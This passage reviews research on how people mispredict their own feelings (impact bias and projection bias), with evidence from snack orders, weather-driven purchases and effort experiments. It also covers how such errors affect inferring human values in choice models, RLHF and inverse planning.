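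Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias. According to Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raise the figure for delayed questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53, which is statistically different from zero. The corrections raise the figure for immediate questions about the event from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

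Much of this second change comes from a few coding decisions. For example, in studies of people who had bought something, the critics treated the price as bad news for everyone, although some buyers were pleased with it. Levine and colleagues object that Wilson and Gilbert recoded individual studies instead of stating a rule and applying it to all of them. They add that with only seven studies in a category, a few decisions can easily change whether its average is statistically significant. People's errors were largest when they answered a general question after a delay, even when the experiments meant to reduce the bias were excluded.

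The two sides also disagree about what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert think it makes no sense to call two minutes a delay, since people will still be thinking about what happened. Levine and colleagues found in an experiment that a short distraction was enough to produce a large apparent error. One group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Among other people who read the article, those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, which was not reliably lower. Those who first answered questions about things like the quality of the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

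Unclear question wording seems to make the impact bias look bigger than it is, but some bias remains even when the question is clear. The critics' strongest numbers depend on contested coding, and so does the claim that people make no error about their feelings towards an event.

The feelings a person had in mind when she chose also matter for inferring her values. Someone ordering dessert wants to enjoy it while she is eating it and paying attention to it, so a specific question asked at the table measures the relevant feeling. But suppose a woman correctly predicts that she will feel 3 points happier whenever she thinks about her new house, and she thinks about it for only a tenth of the day. If the house makes no difference the rest of the time, it adds 0.3 points to her average happiness. The specific question would show no error. But if she bought the house because she expected her days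 to be 3 points better, her choice overstates its effect on her happiness tenfold.

### Accurate on average

A group can have an average error of zero while most of its members are wrong. In the exam study, students were right on average about how they would feel about their grades, but the correlation between individual students' predicted and reported feelings was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues think this is partly because "a lower grade than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to failing the exam. But weak correlations are common. A review they cite, by Mathieu and Gosling, found an average of 0.28 across 16 studies.

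An economist valuing a policy for a large population may be able to accept this, because individual errors in opposite directions partly cancel. An app that chooses dessert for one diner can't rely on that. The correlations also don't directly measure the errors that matter to the app, because they compare people with one another. A diner who rates every dish two points higher than other people do, both before and after eating, will raise the correlation even if she is very bad at predicting which dish she will like best.

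According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. This helps when the choice is between a pleasant event and an unpleasant one, but not when both are pleasant.

### Rating scales that move

All these comparisons assume that a person means the same thing by a 5 when she makes her forecast as when she reports her experience. Bernheim's worry about how colostomy patients use the happiness scale applies to dialysis patients too. Suppose a healthy woman predicts that life on dialysis would be a 5, and she is right about how it will feel. After a year on dialysis among much sicker people, she calls the same feeling a 7. Her forecast error appears to be −2, but she made no error. Following the same person over time doesn't solve this, because her use of the scale has changed along with her health.

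The German data are partly protected against changes in how people use the satisfaction scale. Because people made their predictions after the event, a change of scale caused by the event would affect the prediction and the later report equally. Only a further change during the next five years would look like a forecast error. Odermatt and Stutzer tested for such a change by comparing people's ratings of how satisfied they had been a year earlier with the ratings they gave at the time. The two should differ if people had started using the scale differently. There was no significant difference for widowhood and unemployment. The test wasn't informative for disability and marriage, and it depends on memory, which has its own biases.

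An interview can also distort the forecast. Someone recently widowed may not feel comfortable telling an interviewer that she expects to be happier in five years. And since the question about the future always came straight after the one about the present, some people may have repeated roughly the same number without thinking. Odermatt and Stutzer doubt that this explains their results. If it did, people should have mispredicted their satisfaction after every event that changed it. But those who had just separated were much less satisfied than before and still predicted their recovery well.

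### Learning to forecast feelings

The diner has eaten dessert on a full stomach many times, yet she still mispredicts how much she will enjoy it. Her history suggests that forecast errors matter for familiar choices as well as new or rare ones, because people don't reliably learn from their mistakes. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (*Emotion*, 2025) uses existing data from 4,607 people and four new experiments with 1,806 to examine whether people learn from these errors. Participants predicted how they would feel in tasks such as giving or stealing money, then reported how they did feel.

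Participants' errors in predicting their feelings shrank as they went along. The improvement carried over from stealing money to giving it, and from predictions of pride or guilt to predictions of feeling good or bad in general. Their errors grew when the experimenters forced them to change their choices, which shouldn't happen if they had simply learned to report whatever they had predicted.

The improvement depended on reporting feelings. People who had done the task before without being asked how they felt didn't improve in the same way. This may explain why someone can order the same disappointing dessert for years. It is also a problem for the procedure at the start of this section, because rating every meal may make the diner better at forecasting. An analyst who measured her error over many rated meals could then underestimate the error in her earlier, unrated orders.

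Errors in predicting feelings were often related to what people chose, but the decline in those errors over time wasn't. This suggests that better forecasts may not lead to different choices, although these were online experiments about money and other people, so the result may not hold for food or jobs.

### From rating points to choices

To correct an inferred value, the analyst must convert the forecast error from rating points into the units of the choice model. The person in the opening example expected meal A to be better than meal B by 0.4 points (6.4 minus 6), and her choices imply a gap of 0.2 in the logit formula. If only expected enjoyment influenced her choices, one rating point equals 0.5 in the formula. Her forecast errors for the two meals differ by 2.4 points, which converts to 1.2. The corrected gap is 0.2 minus 1.2, or −1, so meal B is better by 1 in the formula's units.

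An analyst who subtracted 2.4 directly, without the conversion, would get −2.2, more than double the true gap. The conversion is harder if something besides expected enjoyment influenced her choice. If A was cheaper, for example, part of the 0.2 came from the price. The analyst would then need her choices and forecasts for many pairs of meals at different prices to find out how much a point of expected enjoyment affects her choices.

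The analyst also needs the errors for the specific options the person was comparing. An average error for meals doesn't help, because an error that is the same for every option cancels out in the comparison. The University of Basel's press release *Happiness research* (2019), about Odermatt and Stutzer's study, says the risk of misprediction is greatest when people trade off things to which they adapt very differently. It adds that people tend to get used to material goods easily and to social circumstances less easily. An error measured for cars or kitchens is therefore a poor guide to the error someone makes in predicting how she will feel about moving away from her friends.

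The German figures show that the forecasting error for one event can be misleading when used to correct forecasts about another. People who had just become disabled expected to be 0.491 points below their old level of satisfaction in five years. Correcting this forecast with the error for widowhood, 0.634 points of excess pessimism, would put them 0.143 points above their old level. They were actually 0.291 points below it.

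Borrowing the bias as a share of the change, instead of as a number of points, works better but not reliably. Widowed people failed to foresee about 50% of the change in their satisfaction over the following years. Odermatt and Stutzer call this share α, as in the projection-bias formula, although theirs also includes mistakes about future circumstances. If the analyst assumes the same share for disability, the estimated outcome is −0.33, close to the actual −0.29. For marriage the estimate is +0.06, and the actual figure was +0.07. But for unemployment it is +0.08 instead of −0.16, which would mean that losing a job does no lasting harm. For separation it is +0.70, a large and lasting gain. People who had just separated in fact recovered fully, as they had expected, so they had no pessimism to correct.

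## Detecting the error in choices made in different states

Analysts can also detect forecast errors from choices alone, which avoids having to reconcile the different units of forecasts and ratings. If a person orders food today to eat next week, her enjoyment will depend on how hungry she is then, so her hunger today shouldn't affect her order. If it does, it has probably biased her forecast.

The test compares the choices of people who choose in different states but will consume in the same one. It detects only errors that vary with the state in which people choose. A diner who overrates dessert by the same amount whether she is hungry or full would pass the test, and so would someone who always exaggerates how long a disappointment will last.

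### Snacks ordered a week ahead

Infante and colleagues' example of workers ordering snacks a week ahead comes from an experiment that Read and van Leeuwen (1998) report in *Predicting Hunger*. They ran it at banks, insurance companies, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. People chose between fruit and less healthy snacks such as crisps and chocolate bars. The researchers varied whether people ordered after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told each person at which of those two times the snack would arrive. This gave four groups of 50 people.

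| State when choosing | State when the snack arrives | Chose an unhealthy snack | Logit gap in favour of unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | +1.27 |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | −0.32 |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | +0.24 |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | −1.05 |

Being hungry when ordering a snack raised the share of unhealthy choices by 16 percentage points among people who would be full when it arrived, and by 22 points among those who would be hungry. Chance alone would produce an effect this large in fewer than 1 in 200 experiments. People also allowed for their future hunger, but not enough.

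Hunger is a good state for this test. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that people have had plenty of experience with it, so inexperience can't explain their mistakes. The slides add that the familiar finding that hungry people buy more groceries is less clear evidence. One reason may be that a hungry shopper can eat some of the food on the way home, which makes her hunger a sensible reason to buy it. The workers in Amsterdam had to wait a week for their food, so their hunger when choosing was not a sensible reason to choose it.

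### A rough estimate of α

The percentages also allow a rough estimate of α, the strength of projection bias, although neither Read and van Leeuwen nor Loewenstein and colleagues calculate one from them. It relies on an interpretation that Loewenstein and colleagues suggest, in which people who were in the same state on both occasions chose according to their true tastes. The true gap in favour of an unhealthy snack is then +1.27 for hungry people and −1.05 for sated ones. For the people who chose while hungry but would be sated, the projection-bias formula gives:

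−0.32 = (1 − α) × (−1.05) + α × 1.27

The solution is α = 0.31. For the people who chose while sated but would be hungry, it gives:

0.24 = (1 − α) × 1.27 + α × (−1.05)

Here α = 0.44. On these figures, people's forecasts missed between a third and a half of the change in their tastes.

With 50 people per group, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction, so the true values could easily be the same, and the lower one could be close to zero. Small changes in the counts also shift the estimates. One of Read and van Leeuwen's tables implies 44% and 54% for the two mismatched groups, instead of the 42% and 56% they report elsewhere. This difference of one person per group raises the estimates to 0.35 and 0.48.

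The calculation also assumes that the four groups had the same tastes on average, and it treats 50 people as one person choosing 50 times. It uses the time of day to measure hunger, although people may also be more tired at five o'clock than after lunch. Finally, it assumes that people ordered what they expected to enjoy most.

Even a precise α for hunger might not apply to other changes in taste. Read and van Leeuwen mention studies by Kahneman and Snell in which people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of a food or a piece of music. Projection bias would make people underestimate how quickly they would tire, so an analyst who corrected those forecasts with an α of 0.4 would make them less accurate.

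### What the workers took on the day

When Read and van Leeuwen came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. Most people who had ordered a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one, including 62% of them in the group that was sated both times and 82% in the group that was hungry both times. Hardly anyone switched the other way. Given these switching rates, about 90% of the hungry group and 76% of the sated group ended up with an unhealthy snack.

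If those final choices show people's true tastes, then the assumption behind the estimates of α is wrong. The true gaps in favour of an unhealthy snack would be about +2.2 for hungry people and +1.15 for sated ones. A forecast with projection bias is a weighted average of the two, so it must lie between them. But the gaps in the two mismatched groups were −0.32 and +0.24, which no value of α from 0 to 1 could produce, so something other than projection bias must have led people to order fruit.

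Read and van Leeuwen think it was an attempt at self-control. People who were hungry at five o'clock and would be hungry at the same time a week later could predict what they would want from what they wanted at that moment. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The smokers know how much they want to smoke, but they demand more restraint of themselves later than now.

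A difference between women and men supports this explanation. Earlier research had found that women were more likely than men to see sweet foods as pleasurable but unhealthy, so Read and van Leeuwen predicted that women would give in to temptation more. When ordering in advance, women chose slightly fewer unhealthy snacks than men, though this difference could be due to chance. On the day, however, women took significantly more than men.

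The final choices aren't a perfect measure of taste either. Many people felt they ought to take what they had ordered, and the researchers had to remind them they could change. People who had ordered fruit were also more likely to end up with fruit than people who hadn't but were equally hungry on the day, which suggests the earlier order still influenced them.

An analyst therefore has to decide which choices to trust, as with the woman who refuses an anaesthetic before labour and then asks for one. If the aim is to give people what they want when they think ahead, an α of 0.3 or 0.4 gives a reasonable correction. If the aim is their enjoyment while eating, the same correction leaves most of the difference. For workers who will be sated, it would predict that 26% want an unhealthy snack, but about three quarters took one.

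### Coats, convertibles and swimming pools

People might be more careful when they spend their own money. Economists have used the weather to test this, because it changes how useful some goods are and buyers can't control it.

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied mail orders for cold-weather items. Someone who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much she will value it. By the time it arrives, the weather is likely to be milder, and she may send it back. Conlin and colleagues estimate that ordering on a day that is 30°F colder raises the probability of a return by 3.95%. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, give the same effect as 0.57 percentage points. Together these figures imply that customers return about 144 of every 1,000 items ordered on the milder day and about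 150 of those ordered on the colder one.

Such a small effect doesn't mean α is small. Most people who order a coat would keep it whatever the weather had been, so the bias shows only in customers who were close to undecided. To measure α, an economist has to specify how much more a coat is worth on a cold day than on a mild one. Conlin and colleagues estimated a structural model as well as the effect on returns.

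Busse and colleagues studied cars, which cost much more than coats, using records of more than 40 million sales of new and used vehicles in the United States between 2001 and 2008. When the temperature was 20°F above normal for the time of year, convertibles' share of sales rose by 0.22 percentage points, an increase of about 8.5% on their usual share of 2.6%. Even an unusually warm week in November raised convertible sales, although buyers had a whole winter ahead of them. Extra warmth made no difference above about 80°F, where a hotter day presumably doesn't make an open roof any more pleasant.

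Other vehicles fit the same pattern. A snowstorm of about 10 inches raised four-wheel-drive vehicles' share of sales by about 2 percentage points over the next two to three weeks, from a normal level of 33.5%. Black cars, which get hot in the sun, sold less well in warm and sunny weather.

Busse and colleagues used data on more than four million purchases to compare sales of the same house at different times of year. A house with a swimming pool sold for about 0.4% more when the buyer signed the contract in summer rather than winter, after allowing for the seasonal pattern in all house prices. For an average house with a pool, that is about $1,600. Central air conditioning also added more to the price in summer.

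House buyers who agreed to a purchase in August valued pools very highly, which is hard to explain as sensible planning. Buyers usually complete a purchase about two months after agreeing to it, so these buyers would move in around October, the worst time to acquire a pool.

Projection bias should also lead people who buy houses in winter to value fireplaces more, but Busse and colleagues found no evidence of that. The evidence from houses is therefore weaker than the result for pools alone suggests.

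An analyst who estimated the value of a pool from summer sales would get a higher figure than one who used winter sales. Both figures may be wrong, because summer buyers may think too much about hot days and winter buyers too little. If α were the same for both groups, the true value would lie between the two prices, at a point that depends on how much of the year is warm. But an analyst can't work out α from the $1,600 difference alone, because nobody knows how far apart the prices would be if buyers expected the season at purchase to last forever.

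### Other explanations for the effect of weather

A sunny day might change only when people buy. Someone who has already decided on a convertible could wait for good weather to shop, and her purchase would then be no evidence about her forecast of how much she'll enjoy the car. In that case, sales should fall in the weeks after a warm spell, because some of the usual buyers would already have bought. Busse and colleagues found that such shifts from week to week couldn't explain the rise in convertible sales, or most of the rise in four-wheel-drive sales.

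Buyers may also learn more about a convertible in warm weather, when it is easier to test-drive with the roof down. But clear skies raised sales too, and clouds don't prevent a test drive. The weather also affected previous convertible owners, who had less to learn.

Impatience is a more serious alternative explanation in principle. A buyer who cares a great deal about the next few days has a good reason to buy a convertible when those days will be sunny. Busse and colleagues reply that people keep cars for years, so even very strong impatience can't easily account for effects of this size. Impatience explains the purchases of houses with pools even less well, since the buyers couldn't use the pool for about two months.

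Joe and Uri (2016) raise a different objection, about the statistics, in *Controlling the Weather*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. They argue that studies of weather don't do enough to separate it from the season. Researchers usually compare days within the same month or week, but in Philadelphia the average temperature rises from 39°F on 1 March to 50°F on 31 March. A comparison within March would therefore count normal late-March temperatures as unusually warm, and the effect of anything else that changes during the month could look like an effect of temperature.

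Seasonal patterns can create a false relationship even after controlling for the month or the week. In one test, the temperature in Philadelphia predicted the length of the day in Bangkok despite these controls, although the weather in one city can't affect daylight in the other. The relationship disappeared after controlling for the average temperature on each calendar date over many years.

Devin Pope, one of the researchers on the car study, reran the convertible analysis with this extra control, and the result held up. The post mentions no such check for coats, although coat returns are its example of a question that monthly controls can't answer. Suppose that people order more presents late in November than early in the month, and that presents are more likely to be returned. Late November is also colder, so with only monthly controls, the extra returns of presents could look like an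 effect of the cold.

Buyers might also mispredict the weather rather than their own enjoyment. Someone who buys a convertible on a warm day may expect an unusually warm year. Busse and colleagues say this explanation is difficult to separate from projection bias, and they don't try to do so. They think mistaken weather predictions are the less likely explanation because information about the weather is easy to find, unlike information about future enjoyment. They also cite a study in which Brown University students estimated local temperatures reasonably well for different days of the year.

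Salience is harder to rule out. On a sunny day, a buyer notices the folding roof and thinks about driving with it down. She may know how little she would enjoy that in January, but she isn't thinking about January. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day*, the researchers attribute the effect to "projection bias or salience". Buyers also traded in their convertibles much sooner if they had bought them during a warm spell. This suggests that many of the purchases were mistakes, but we would expect it under either explanation.

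Buchheim and Kolaska (2017), in *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor-Movie Tickets*, chose a setting that removes some of these problems. An advance ticket for an outdoor cinema is valid for only one evening, so only the weather on that evening should matter to the customer. She can't use the ticket to enjoy sunshine on the day she books, and she has nothing to test-drive. But they list extrapolation from the current weather, projection bias and salience as possible reasons why the weather at the time of booking could still matter, so the test can detect a mistake without identifying its cause.

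The cause of the error may not matter much to an analyst who only wants to correct an inferred value, because an estimate that gives too much weight to a sunny day needs a similar adjustment either way. It does matter to someone who wants to help the buyer. A reminder about January should help if she had forgotten it, but may do little if she remembers January and misjudges how it will feel.

### Betting on one's own choice

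Most of these studies rely on what people ordered, and an order can be a forecast or an attempt at self-control. Köszegi and Rabin propose a way to find out which option a person expects to choose. The experimenter lets her attach a small sum of money to one option on a future menu, and she gets the money only if she later picks that option. If she expects to pick the chocolate, she should attach the money to it, even if she wishes she would pick the apple.

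The method requires the sum to be too small to change what she will pick, since otherwise she could attach it to the apple to get herself to eat it. She must also prefer getting the money with the option she picks to having it attached to an option she turns down, as almost everyone would.

Suppose a diner will choose between a starter and a main course on a later day. If she is hungry today, she bets that she will choose the main course, and if she is full today, she bets on the starter. When the day comes, she always picks the main course if she is hungry then and the starter if she is full. She therefore loses her bet whenever her hunger has changed. A mistaken forecast is a much more natural explanation for her bets than a taste for betting on main courses when she is hungry.

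Weak self-control can't easily explain these bets. A person who wants to restrain her future self might bet on the starter, but she would have the same reason to do so whether she was hungry or full today. Köszegi and Rabin know of no self-control problem in which the behaviour a person wants to commit herself to depends on her present state but not her future one.

They also describe a version for cases in which nobody can observe how hungry people are. Imagine a canteen with 20 equally popular lunches. Each customer can choose to bet in advance on one lunch, gaining 10 cents if she later picks it and losing 10 cents if she picks anything else. Suppose everyone bets, but their later picks are unrelated to the lunches they named. Each customer then wins only one time in 20 and loses 9 cents on average. Anyone who knew how changeable her tastes were would have declined the bet. Projection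 bias explains why the customers accept it, because they take what they fancy today as a guide to what they will fancy later.

Bets are harder to interpret when choices are partly random, as in the logit model. Suppose a person watches television three times in four when she could exercise, yet bets that she will exercise. She may have overestimated her willpower, or she may want the bet as an extra reason to exercise on days when she is wavering. Köszegi and Rabin admit that they found no way to measure beliefs in such cases. The bets also show only what she expects to choose, not how much she expects to enjoy it.

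### Tiredness and impatience

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) separated misprediction from impatience by using work instead of food. Over seven weeks, 100 participants decided how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted how many tasks they would choose to do immediately when a later date arrived.

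To measure impatience, Augenblick and Rabin compared how many tasks participants chose to do now with how many they chose to do later. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. In their model, a person gives full weight to effort she has to make now but multiplies everything later by a constant, which they estimate at 0.83. Economists call this constant β, but it is unrelated to the β of the logit model.

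Augenblick and Rabin estimate from the participants' predictions that participants foresaw at most 24% of this impatience. Suppose a participant would agree to do 100 tasks next week but only 89 if she had to start now. She would foresee fewer than three of the 11 tasks she will drop, and would predict that she will do about 97.

One experiment tested for projection bias by comparing participants who had just been working with those who hadn't. Those who had just finished some tasks wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks than the others. This is a mistake when the work is for a later day, because the participants will have recovered by then. Impatience wouldn't produce this difference, since it depends on when the work takes place and not on how tired the person is when she decides.

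An analyst who observed only tired people turning down work for next week would overestimate how much they dislike the work. An analyst who observed only people turning down work for today would also overestimate it, but because those people are impatient. The two errors need different corrections, and the experiment shows that an analyst can need both for the same person.

How much impatience such experiments find depends on their design. In the 2024 experiment *Task completion without commitment*, 50 of 82 participants behaved consistently over time in every test, and 29 of those 50 did the unpleasant task on the first day whenever they could. A model like Augenblick and Rabin's would need a constant above 1 to fit this tendency to finish early. By contrast, Reddinger (2025) found that workers dividing 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks were far more impatient when they knew for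 certain that their choice would take effect. Many experiments carry out only one of each participant's choices, picked at random, so they may underestimate impatience. An analyst who relied on them could mistake some of the remaining impatience for a forecast error.

### Predicting what other people want

People also project their present state onto others. In an experiment described by Loewenstein and colleagues, some participants received a coffee mug and others didn't. Owners wanted an average of $6.37 to sell their mugs, while buyers would pay only $1.85 for one. The experimenters then asked each group to guess the other group's price, and rewarded accurate guesses. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39.

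Both groups knew whether the other group's prices were higher or lower than their own, but they underestimated the difference. Applying the projection-bias formula to other people, with the guesser's own price in place of her present tastes, gives an α of 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers. Both values are close to the higher estimate from the snack data, although the mug data involve a different state and a different kind of prediction.

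Someone who knows nothing about strangers except that they are human can reasonably treat her own tastes as evidence about theirs. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2024), in *Failures in Forecasting*, designed an experiment to rule out this inference as an explanation. One group of participants said how willing they were to continue a tedious task after doing either a few rounds or many. A second group, who also worked on the task, predicted the answers of fresh workers and of tired ones.

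The predictors knew how much work the workers had done and had tried the task themselves, but they still projected their own current tastes onto the workers. A predictor's own tiredness is no evidence that a fresh worker is tired, so this projection can't be a sensible use of limited information. Some evidence also suggests that a person's tiredness distorts her predictions about others more than her predictions about her own future.

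This matters for RLHF when raters judge outputs on behalf of other people. Suppose a rater has to decide whether a user would prefer a long, careful answer or a short one. If she is fresh, she may enjoy the long answer and expect the user to enjoy it too, even if he says he has been working all night. If she is tired at the end of a shift, she may choose the short one for a user who has the whole morning to read. A reward function learned from her choices would then partly reflect how tired she was, as well as what users want.

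With many raters in different states, some of these errors might cancel out. They won't if most raters are in one state and most users in another, for instance if the raters are calm and paid to concentrate while the users are worried and in a hurry. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch studied willingness to work, not ratings of AI outputs, so the size of the effect on raters is unknown. A developer could measure part of it by randomly assigning the same comparisons to raters at the start and the end of their shifts. The users' needs would be the same in both cases, so a systematic difference in the ratings would have to come from the raters.

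## Building the forecast error into the model of choice

An analyst who expects people to mispredict their enjoyment can write the mistake into the forward model. The logit formula stays as it was, but the utilities in it become predicted utilities, each with two parts:

predicted utility = true utility + forecast error

The error needs a definite structure, because an error that could take any value would explain any choice. Under projection bias, it has to equal α times the difference between the person's present and future enjoyment. The person choosing between meals A and B likes A better by 2 while she is hungry, so her predicted gap is:

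predicted gap = g + α × (2 − g)

Here g is again the gap she will experience after her snack. Other kinds of error need a model with a different structure. For the woman who overrates a larger house, the analyst could multiply the effect of the house by one unknown number and the effect of the commute by another.

### Inferring tastes and bias together

The analyst now has two unknowns, g and α. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each pair of values in the light of the data:

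P(g, α | choices, forecasts) ∝ P(choices | g, α) × P(forecasts | g, α) × P(g) × P(α)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "proportional to". The analyst multiplies the four terms on the right for every pair, then scales the products so that they add up to 1. Statisticians call the scaled products the posterior.

P(choices | g, α) is the probability of the choices she made, given particular values of g and α. Those values determine her predicted gap, and the logit formula turns that gap into a probability p of picking A. If she picked A 55 times in 100, P(choices | g, α) is p^55 × (1 − p)^45.

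P(forecasts | g, α) is likewise the probability of the forecasts she stated, given g and α. Suppose one point on her rating scale is worth 0.5 in the logit formula, as in the earlier example. If her predicted gap is 0.2, she should say she expects to enjoy A about 0.4 points more. If her answers are typically off by one point, a single answer is as informative about the predicted gap as 16 choices. But forecasts made in a single state still can't separate g from α.

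P(g) is the analyst's prior for her tastes, meaning how probable each value of g seemed before the data came in. It can draw on anything else the analyst knows about her. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Prior knowledge that Ben hates anchovies would give an AI system evidence that he took the can by mistake.

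P(α) is the prior for the strength of the bias, and it can come from studies of other people's forecasts. Multiplying the two priors assumes that the strength of a person's bias is independent of what she likes.

Suppose that only two pairs are possible. In one, her forecasts are accurate and A is better by 0.2. In the other, α is 0.4 and B is better by 1. Both pairs imply a predicted gap of 0.2, so they explain her choices and forecasts equally well, and the first two terms of the formula cancel out of the comparison. If the analyst initially thought the biased pair was four times as probable as the unbiased one, it still is, so there is an 80% chance that B is better. Serving A would fall short of always serving the better one by an average of 0.8 per meal, while serving B would fall short by 0.04.

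### A range for meals A and B

The snack orders in Amsterdam gave rough estimates of 0.31 and 0.44 for α. If her bias is somewhere between them, and unlimited choices have fixed her predicted gap at 0.2, the true gap is between:

(0.2 − 2 × 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = −0.61

and

(0.2 − 2 × 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = −1.21

B is better throughout the range, so the analyst knows which meal to serve if they are otherwise equal. But B's advantage is twice as large at one end of the range as at the other. If B cost her enough extra to cancel an advantage of 0.9, the analyst wouldn't know which meal was better for her overall.

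With only 100 choices, the predicted gap is also uncertain, by about 0.4 in either direction. The range for the true gap then widens to between −0.04 and −1.92, which still favours B, but only barely at −0.04.

The conclusion also depends on the range for α, which comes from other people choosing other food. Each estimate had a margin of error of about 0.3. A is the better meal if α is below 0.1, and we can't firmly rule that out from the snack data.

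### A model of temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built a joint model of this kind for people who have false beliefs or weak self-control. They represent a person by five unknowns: her beliefs about which restaurants are open, how much she likes each one, whether she discounts the future and, if so, foresees that she will, how steeply she discounts, and how reliably she picks the best option. Each restaurant gives her an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later. She divides a utility d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient she is. With k = 1, a donut one step away counts for half as much as one in her hand. Evans and colleagues gave every unknown a uniform prior between fixed limits and computed the posterior over a grid of combinations.

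Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way, and goes in. She is "naive" in this model because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth has similar tastes but does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. Under the model, Alice's path implies that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe better than the donut store, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much better that she could resist the donuts.

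In another example, the same person goes to the donut store twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's long route to the cafe. The model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe. A version that doesn't allow for weak self-control infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as random.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In one experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker preferred the cafe rated four explanations for her route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In a second experiment, 71 people who did not know the walker's preference wrote their own explanations. The three most common types were also the three the model ranked highest, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of weak self-control.

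In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 27 of them (54%) inferred that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 59%, but it is weak evidence, because people could easily produce the same result by guessing. The share of people who reach a conclusion is also a different quantity from the probability that the conclusion is true.

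Human judgement is a questionable standard for checking inferences about what people value, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives. It would be especially unsuitable when people mispredict what they will enjoy, because people project their own present tastes onto others. For example, hungry judges might agree with a hungry diner that she will love the dessert, even if she will be too full by then to enjoy it.

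The model can also sort behaviour only into the categories its designers gave it. In an interview with Davey, *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018), Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Going to the party could reflect a bias, or the person might value living for the moment.

### From false beliefs to mispredicted tastes

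In Evans and colleagues' model, people know exactly how much they would enjoy each meal, because the model uses the same utility function for planning a meal and for eating it.

To model mispredicted enjoyment, the analyst has to separate predicted enjoyment from actual enjoyment. Utility must depend on a state such as hunger, which changes as the person walks and eats. The person uses the projection-bias formula to value a later meal when planning, but gets the meal's true value when eating it. The analyst infers α along with the other unknowns, and bases recommendations only on the true values.

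The formula applies to how each moment feels, not to the value of a whole plan. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) models work this way, with a person projecting how unpleasant working feels at the moment. If she has weak self-control, the model represents it separately through discounting.

Reusing the part of the model that handles false beliefs wouldn't be enough to capture projection bias. In Evans and colleagues' model, people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule as they observe more, whereas the forecasts of someone with projection bias change with her current state and don't become steadily more accurate.

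### Learning the bias from data

So far the analyst has had to specify the error in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah and colleagues tried to learn it from behaviour instead. They modelled the person's way of deciding with a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a plan of movement.

The first method trains the network to reproduce a person's behaviour in 7,000 tasks with known rewards. It then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that make it reproduce her behaviour in 1,000 new tasks. The second method uses no known rewards. It starts with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

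The tests used simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly, while others were naive or sophisticated about temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each also had a noisy version that chose by the logit rule. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the true reward a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the average over all 12 types and the results for four of them.

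| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes logit choice | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-perfect start | Exact planner, no bias assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Naive, noisy | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |

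On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming either of the usual models. But the network was an imperfect planner, which reduced accuracy. For a person who planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the first learning method recovered only 87%. The exact calculation assumed that people had no bias, yet it did better than both learning methods for every biased person whose choices weren't noisy. It failed badly for some people whose choices were noisy. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers will need to combine flexible learning with existing knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

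The wrong assumption may not work as well for forecasts of enjoyment. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased walker often still ends up on the best square and stays there, so the learner can tell which square is best. The hungry person's choices, however, would lead the learner to infer the wrong meal.

Both methods also assume that a person decides the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different tasks.

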